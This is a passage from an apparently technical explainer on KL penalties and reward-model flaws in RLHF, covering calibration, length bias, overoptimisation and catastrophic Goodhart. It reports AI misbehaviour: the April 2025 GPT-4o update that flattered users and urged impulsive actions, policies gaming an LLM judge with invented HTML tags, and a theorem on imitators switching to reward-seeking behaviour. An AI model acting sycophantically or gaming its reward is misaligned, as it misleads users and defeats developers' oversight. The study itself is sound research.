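Longer responses also weaken the theoretical guarantees. Luo and colleagues prove that the average reward on an old task can fall by no more than the reward's range times √(HD/2), where H is the maximum number of tokens and D is the mean per-token divergence, averaged over the old policy's responses. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a maximum of 1,000 tokens, a D of 0.02 gives a limit of 3.2, which is uninformative because the reward can't fall by more than 1. To guarantee a fall of at most 0.1, D would have to be at most 0.00002. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but a typical per-token divergence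 isn't enough to show that.

### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-N sampling provides a useful yardstick because, for n samples from the reference model, a short formula gives its divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling, ln n − (n−1)/n, follows from ranking the reference model's responses by score. Let u be the fraction of responses that score below a given one. For the reference model, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating this gives n × u^(n−1), which is how many times as likely selection makes a response at rank u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

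At n = 16, the result is 1.84 nats. The very best responses become 16 times as likely, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. If exactly the worse half of responses have a property, its frequency falls from 50% to 0.0015%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the corresponding expression for forward KL, n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16.

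Beirami and colleagues proved that the reverse KL formula is in general only an upper bound. Researchers had long treated it as exact. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), for example, used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to calculate a divergence of about 10 nats for a run with n = 60,000. The simplest counterexample from Beirami and colleagues is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the better output becomes almost certain and the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

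The formula overstates the divergence when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. δ is easily that small when answers are long and varied, but not when they are short and factual. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously without gaps, and that it remains an upper bound when different responses share a score.

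With a verifiable reward, many answers usually share the same score. If a quarter of the reference model's answers are correct and ties are broken at random, best-of-16 raises the share of correct answers to 99%. The relative probabilities within the correct answers and within the wrong ones stay the same, so the KL divergence comes entirely from the change in how often answers are correct. It is 1.32 nats, compared with 1.84 from the best-of-n formula.

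A softer version of best-of-n picks among the n samples at random, favoring high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound for it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) keeps the reference model and the range of rewards fixed, changes only which responses receive the high rewards, and finds that an estimate from samples follows the true divergence much more closely than a bound based on the range of rewards.

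### Reading a reported figure

A developer who knows the reverse KL divergence of whole responses on a particular prompt can work out how much the frequency of any behaviour could have changed on that prompt. The part of the divergence that comes from the change in frequency cannot exceed the total, which gives these limits.

| KL on the prompt (nats) | Possible range for a 10% behaviour | Possible range for a 99% behaviour |
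|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.6% to 16.5% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% to 26% | 92% to 100% |
| 1 | 0% to 69% | 64% to 100% |
| 5 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

For a quick estimate, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any property's frequency to √(KL/2), which is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 percentage points, so the inequality no longer rules out any change.

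These limits apply to individual prompts and are informative only when the divergence is small. Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on the divergence could help risk-management teams ensure that a deployed model stays close to a safe reference model. This is reasonable for best-of-n sampling, because the bound holds on every prompt. If the reference model shows a behaviour 99% of the time, best-of-16 shows it at least 85% of the time, even if the scorer always prefers responses without it, because all 16 samples show the behaviour in 85% of cases. The divergence bound for best-of-16 is 1.84 nats. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can have that same divergence as an average over prompts and have lost the behaviour completely on 40% of them.

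Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. They found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. They add that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while the KL divergence stays small.

A KL figure is therefore most useful for tracking one training setup over time, where a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. Its absolute size means little without knowing the direction of the divergence, the reference model, the prompts, and whether the figure is per token or per response. Even then, an average cannot rule out the loss of a behaviour on a small group of prompts. To check for such a loss, a developer has to sample responses to those prompts and count how often the behaviour appears.

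## Which properties does the reward model push out?

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, and the reward model largely determines the direction. Under the property-odds rule, a property can become rarer even if nobody meant to discourage it.

A reward model can push out a property by rewarding something that tends to accompany its absence. For example, if people choose detailed answers, the reward model can learn to reward length, and short answers then become rare even on questions where they are better. A property can also decline because the compared answers never differed in it. Its effect on the score then depends on the reward model's initial weights and on related features that did differ. Developers can also cause a property to decline by adding a reward signal that favours its absence, even if the signal that had protected it is still part of the total reward.

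### Calibration after post-training

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident on every question and right on 70% of them has an ECE of 0.20.

GPT-4 is the best-known early case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving the model's factuality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves.

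A single change in the policy can make sampled answers more accurate and the model's confidence less calibrated. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each is right at those same rates. The model is perfectly calibrated, and a sampled answer is right 58% of the time. If the reward model scores the more common answer 0.2 higher, then at β = 0.1 the target policy gives that answer 94.5% of the time. A sampled answer is now right 68% of the time, but the model has 94.5% confidence in an answer that is still right only 70% of the time. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't favor confident language, because any score advantage for the likelier answer is enough to cause it.

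Pretraining tends to remove such gaps between confidence and accuracy, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Pretraining minimises the negative log-probability of real text. If a base model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most probable answers there would reduce this loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction remains. They conjecture that pretraining reaches this state, but only where the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Maximising a reward gives no comparable reason to correct overconfidence.

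To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Among three models built from Mistral-7B, the DPO version was clearly worse calibrated than the base or SFT models. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident, so poor calibration in a reasoning model is weak evidence about the reward it was trained on.

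Other papers trace part of the loss to SFT. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that SFT already degrades calibration. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how well the open model OLMo-2 could produce outputs at requested frequencies, a related ability, at every stage of training. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to match the request, was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after training with verifiable rewards. About two-fifths of the increase came from SFT, before any training on preferences or rewards.

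The chat format also contributes to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Results also depend on how calibration is measured. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that calibration got worse on many measures after instruction tuning, but improved on some when the questions weren't multiple-choice.

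A developer who tracks only accuracy will miss the loss of calibration, because accuracy often rises at the same time. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so they favour a model that always guesses. Developers can detect the loss by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy.

### Why reward models favour stated confidence

Models can also state how confident they are. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects reward models. They used RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They made two copies of each response and appended a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Both a conventional reward model and a DPO model used as a reward model consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the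 response was the better or the worse of its pair. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so labellers had rarely judged them.

Leng and colleagues also write that standard reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model worsened calibration, but their figures are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve combinations of dataset and prompting style. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Both before and after training, ECE and accuracy add up to nearly 1, as they would if the model's stated confidence were close to 100% for almost every answer. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 51% before training and 52% after, and guessing would give 50%. Stated confidence therefore barely distinguished right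 answers from wrong ones at either point, and ECE fell because more answers were right.

The training prompts in the standard runs did not include a request for a confidence score, which limited the effect of the reward model's bias. In another run, Leng and colleagues kept the reward model and added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On a test of common-sense questions with step-by-step reasoning, ECE was 0.19 before reinforcement learning, 0.18 after the standard run and 0.27 after the run with confidence requests. Accuracy rose from 71% before training to 72% after the run with confidence requests, so it would not have revealed the worse calibration.

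### Length

Human preference data tend to favour longer responses, and researchers found early on that reward models learn this preference. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tested length alone as a reward by replacing the reward model with a formula that scored each response as its word count divided by 100. At β = 0.1, this reward would multiply the odds of a 300-word response over a 200-word one by 22,000.

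Kim and Seo started from an SFT version of Llama 2 7B and trained it for up to 5,000 steps, with word count as the reward and a KL penalty. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 805 prompts with a much larger public reward model, as a proxy for real quality. That score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of training, while the word-count reward kept rising. The strong reward model therefore gave increasing scores at first to a policy rewarded only for writing more, though some of the early gain may have been genuine, since a longer answer can include something useful. Singhal and colleagues had earlier reported more favourable results from rewarding length, but their runs stopped at 400 steps, which Kim and Seo suspect was too early to see the decline.

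Penalising repeated phrases reduced the later fall. The larger model's score rose reliably only when the reward also measured relevance to the question. Leaving length out of the reward did about as badly as leaving out relevance. The score rose most steadily when Kim and Seo stopped rewarding length only on closed questions, such as how many films a series has, and instead rewarded similarity to a reference answer.

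Early in such a run, neither the training reward nor the independent score reveals the loss of short answers, because both go up. Counting words separately for open and closed questions would reveal it. The later loss of relevance did show up in the larger reward model's score, although that model learned from AI feedback and may share some of the bias towards length.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

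On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began reversing the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they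 sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A calculation shows how a new signal can reverse the effect of an old one. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, the primary signal scores agreement 0.3 lower than disagreement, and user ratings score it 0.5 higher. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, and β is 0.1.

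| Weight on user ratings | Net score for agreeing | Agreement in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | −0.14 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 40% |

In the last row, the primary signal still counts against agreement, but its weight is half the original, so the ratings outweigh it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or a comparison run without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

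This is the clearest real case of a loss that ordinary checks missed. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user results, a decision it later called wrong. It found the problem through two days of monitoring real use, including user feedback. OpenAI did not publish a KL figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the divergence also looked normal.

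OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B results are good. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. Leaving the ratings out would remove one source of pressure toward sycophancy, but sycophancy doesn't depend on them. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested also favoured agreement on many prompts.

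### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score. When preference training starts, the network still contains what the language model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the scores.

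Researchers used ten leading public reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma (two families of open models), to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The effect was medium-sized. Among the ten top-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement, while Llama-based models had 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer, trained on the same comparisons, gave different top answers, "Freedom" and "Love".

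The same difference appeared in the token probabilities of the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and of the pretrained models they were built from. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's pair of reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its biases.

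In these cases, the data left part of the score undetermined, and the pretrained network filled it in. The KL penalty won't correct the resulting bias and may add to it. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and a reward model built on it scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. If the policy starts from the same base model, the target policy at β = 0.1 favors "freedom" by 5.4 to 1.

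All ten models ranked well on RewardBench, so their benchmark results did not reveal the difference that scoring the whole vocabulary did. This evidence covers only reward scores for very short answers and doesn't establish how much a policy trained on those scores would change.

### Better data, explicit terms and ensembles

These biases might all be fixable defects in the reward, and for stated confidence there is good evidence that better data help. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned existing reward models on comparisons that varied only the confidence score, training them to prefer high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. When Llama 3 8B answered the common-sense questions directly, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.17 to 0.12, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The model stated lower confidence overall, but its confidence scores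 did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one went from 58% to 56%.

They also tried correcting the reward directly. They removed the confidence score from each response, scored the rest, and then adjusted the reward. High confidence raised the reward for responses that scored above a running average and lowered it for those that scored below. ECE fell to 0.05 on the same questions, and confidence again separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

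Where a program can check answers, developers can reward calibration explicitly. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, and 0.30 if it states 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared Brier-type rewards with a reward for correctness alone. On a mathematics dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was well calibrated after training with Brier-type rewards and overconfident after training with the correctness reward. Other models and datasets showed a similar pattern, with one exception that the study attributes to badly formatted answers.

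Developers can also repair calibration after preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it further with a penalty on calibration error.

All of these corrections require someone to identify the property first. Kim and Seo's relevance term worked because they had seen their policy write irrelevant text. OpenAI could have penalised sycophancy, but it wasn't measuring sycophancy at the time.

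Reward-model ensembles don't need this advance knowledge. Developers train several reward models and use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This helps with errors that differ between the models. If five models have independent errors of equal size, averaging makes the typical error about 2.2 times smaller. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five share, and neither does a penalty for disagreement, because the models agree on it.

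*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides an indirect comparison. It proposes a method that penalises changes in the size of the signal passing through the network's final layer, and uses GPT-4 to compare the resulting model's responses with those of models trained in other ways. The figures below show how often the proposed method won on Llama 3 8B, so a lower number means the other model did better.

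| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no penalty | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| One reward model, KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
| One reward model, length penalty | 69% | 52% | 58% | 46% |
| Ensemble, average score | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, reduced where models disagree | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |

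All three ensembles were stronger opponents than the single reward model without a KL penalty. None was stronger than a single reward model with a KL penalty on all four tests, and all three were clearly weaker on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues did not compare the opponents with one another directly, and GPT-4, the judge, may share some biases with the reward models. An ensemble built on different base models might cancel some of the inherited biases that Christian and colleagues found, but it would still learn any bias in the training comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers.

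## Does the penalty protect against errors in the reward?

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. It helps most when β happens to stop the policy near the point where real quality peaks, and neither the reward nor the KL divergence shows where that point is.

### Overoptimisation against a known standard

Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximise a proxy's score and tracked its gold score. Because the gold score is correct by definition in this setup, the experiment measures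 exactly how much the proxy's errors affect the policy.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score returns to its starting value when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under the best-of-n formula, and about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the result at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

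Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. At any given divergence, adding one raised the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This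 limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### Why a penalty can act like early stopping

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose the lengths of a reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, and let L be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average. The reward model gives the answer L points, but its real quality is L − L²/4, because some extra detail helps but very long answers waste the reader's time. The target formula then raises the average length by 1/β standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²).

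| β | KL (nats) | Gain in reward | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

In terms of d, the gain in quality is 1.41d − 0.5d², which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. Changing β moves the policy along this curve but cannot raise the curve. The best β is 0.5, and halving it to 0.25 eliminates the gain. If long answers did less harm, so that quality was L − L²/10, the best β would be 0.2. The best β therefore depends on how well the reward matches quality in answers that the reference model rarely gives, which are the least likely to appear in the comparisons.

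### Choosing β without seeing real quality

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a low β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO kept the divergence lower and overoptimised less, with little or no overoptimisation at the largest model size.

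Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their curve, so the data don't clearly favor either formula. The usual training statistics didn't predict the decline: for a given model size, neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking comparisons was clearly related to the win rate.

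Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the change in a response's probability could be explained by its length alone. Length explained more of the change in small models and when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features of the data. If so, a tight penalty can reduce the total change while increasing the share that depends on a crude feature such as length.

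The best β also differs between reward models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Lowering β sharply reduced the policy's overall performance with the smaller reward model. It did less harm with the larger one, and the policy reached a higher score at a lower β. They settled on 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger. They attribute the difference to larger reward models being harder to overoptimise, but part of it could come from the scale of the scores, which they did not normalise. Scale matters because the reward and β affect the target only through their ratio.

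No single β suited every test. At the lowest value that Ivison and colleagues tried, the policy got its best result on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, but did much worse at grade-school mathematics. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval 2 largely measured what training already rewarded. The best stopping point also depended on the test. In a run of three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, while mathematics peaked after one pass and a test of precise instruction-following peaked after half a pass. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have set β much too low, or trained much too long, for the other two tests.

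### Newer tests with learned and checked rewards

More recent experiments found a larger benefit from the penalty when the reward is easy to exploit. Miao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B did better with the KL penalty than without it, as did Llama 2 7B on every test. Their proposed method won 65% of helpfulness comparisons against Llama 2 trained without the penalty, but only 49% against Llama 2 trained with it.

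*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the penalty under two kinds of reward on the same grade-school mathematics problems. One reward came from a program that checked the format and the final answer. The other came from a small language model that was given the true answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems for policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 3.0% and 37.5% before training. The last column shows results for the method the paper proposes.

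| Reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by producing many brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger policy ended up far worse than it started, and the KL penalty prevented this. When a program checked the answers instead, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty mainly held back the smaller policy's learning.

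The collapse to 1.9% doesn't contradict the comparison with early stopping, because accuracy peaked early in the unpenalised runs and a developer watching it could have stopped them there. Gao and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with another experiment, in which Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions against a learned reward model and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. The policy trained with the penalty still won 53% of its comparisons, while the one trained without it won 44%. The penalty therefore seems to have done something that early stopping did not, although they did only one run of each kind at that size.

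Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions, and they place no limit on the distance from the reference model. They reason that a policy exploiting a reward error often sits on a narrow peak, where a small change to its weights would lose much of the reward. Their supporting proof assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and they acknowledge that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong.

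Another experiment replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals during training. In theory, the optimal policy after i resets is the same as for a single run with β divided by i. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed β without resets did as well. How a policy is trained can therefore affect how much it exploits the reward, even when the theoretical optimum is the same.

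### When a few errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that what the penalty can guarantee in theory depends on how often the reward model's error takes extreme values. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. Extreme values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal.

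If the reward is heavy-tailed among the reference model's responses, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by giving a tiny probability to responses with very high rewards. Suppose a response's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Suppose also that the policy raises the probability of rewards above some threshold t to 1/t^0.8, while keeping the relative probabilities of responses the same within the groups above and below t.

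| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference model | Chance of exceeding t, policy | Rise in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.4% | 6 | 0.057 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.00047 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.000001% | 150 | 0.0000005 |

The reward from these responses grows in proportion to the threshold, but the KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made them. The average reward can therefore grow without limit as the divergence shrinks. Almost all the policy's responses are the same as before, so the average of V hardly changes if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

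For a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, however large. Z is then infinite too, so the target formula doesn't define a policy, and no best policy exists.

Even so, a training run with heavy-tailed errors need not end this way. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also achieve a high penalised reward, and the details of training determine which one emerges. With a fixed β, they expect the reward and the divergence to grow together, possibly with some gain in true value. They are more worried about adjusting β to hold the divergence at a set level, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy that has reached that level can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and they think it would lose quality in the process.

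The problem can't arise when the reward has an upper limit, as when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Capping a learned reward also prevents it, but can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that no longer distinguishes a large loss from a ruinous one.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers tested two open ones, built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller one's scores also looked normal, but the larger one's scores on such strings were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings with extreme scores. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35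 nats, and the policy would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a minute fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them. This evidence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart is more a risk for future sources of reward than a problem with these models.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the target grows without limit as β approaches zero.

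In the target formula, the factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of true value V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. True value then has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward model at the same β. The error still adds to the KL divergence. If V and X are normal with equal variance, selecting for error accounts for half of the divergence, and average true value rises by half a point for every point that average reward rises.

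Gao and colleagues worked out this simple case and noted that it couldn't explain their results, because their gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that if reward models have light tails but still overoptimise, the most likely explanation is that error and true value depend on each other. But nobody has ruled out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

The known biases of reward models also make it implausible that the error is independent of quality. A reward model that favours length makes its largest errors on very long answers, whose length also lowers their quality. In the toy example above, the error L²/4 is light-tailed, but quality still falls below its starting point once β drops below 0.25.

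The penalty can also fail when the reward's errors average out to zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 for middling responses, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A reward above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error as from an excellent response. As β falls, nearly all of the target's responses are middling. Kwa and colleagues state that average true value goes to zero under extreme selection. Working through their assumptions gives a limit of one, the top of the middling range, but in either case true value stops improving while the reward keeps growing.

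### Close to the model, far from the people

Even a tight penalty keeps the policy close only to the reference model, which imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its training text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still behave in ways those people never would.

Suppose trusted people never take some action, but a model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 1% because there was too little data to rule it out. The forward KL divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model counts as a good imitation. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

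Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be generating the behaviour it sees. It gives each program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights as data arrive. The proof has four steps:

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened so far, and take any program that predicts the trusted people well.
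2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. This takes some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward, and a search for such a policy.
3. Since the two programs have made identical predictions so far, no data can favour the first over the second. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
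4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). A policy that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ were 30 bits, the divergence would be at most about 21 nats, however long the behaviour then lasted. This limit doesn't depend on how cautious the trusted people were. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL budget extremely slowly.

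No real language model is this ideal imitator, so they looked for the same pattern in a smaller setting. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

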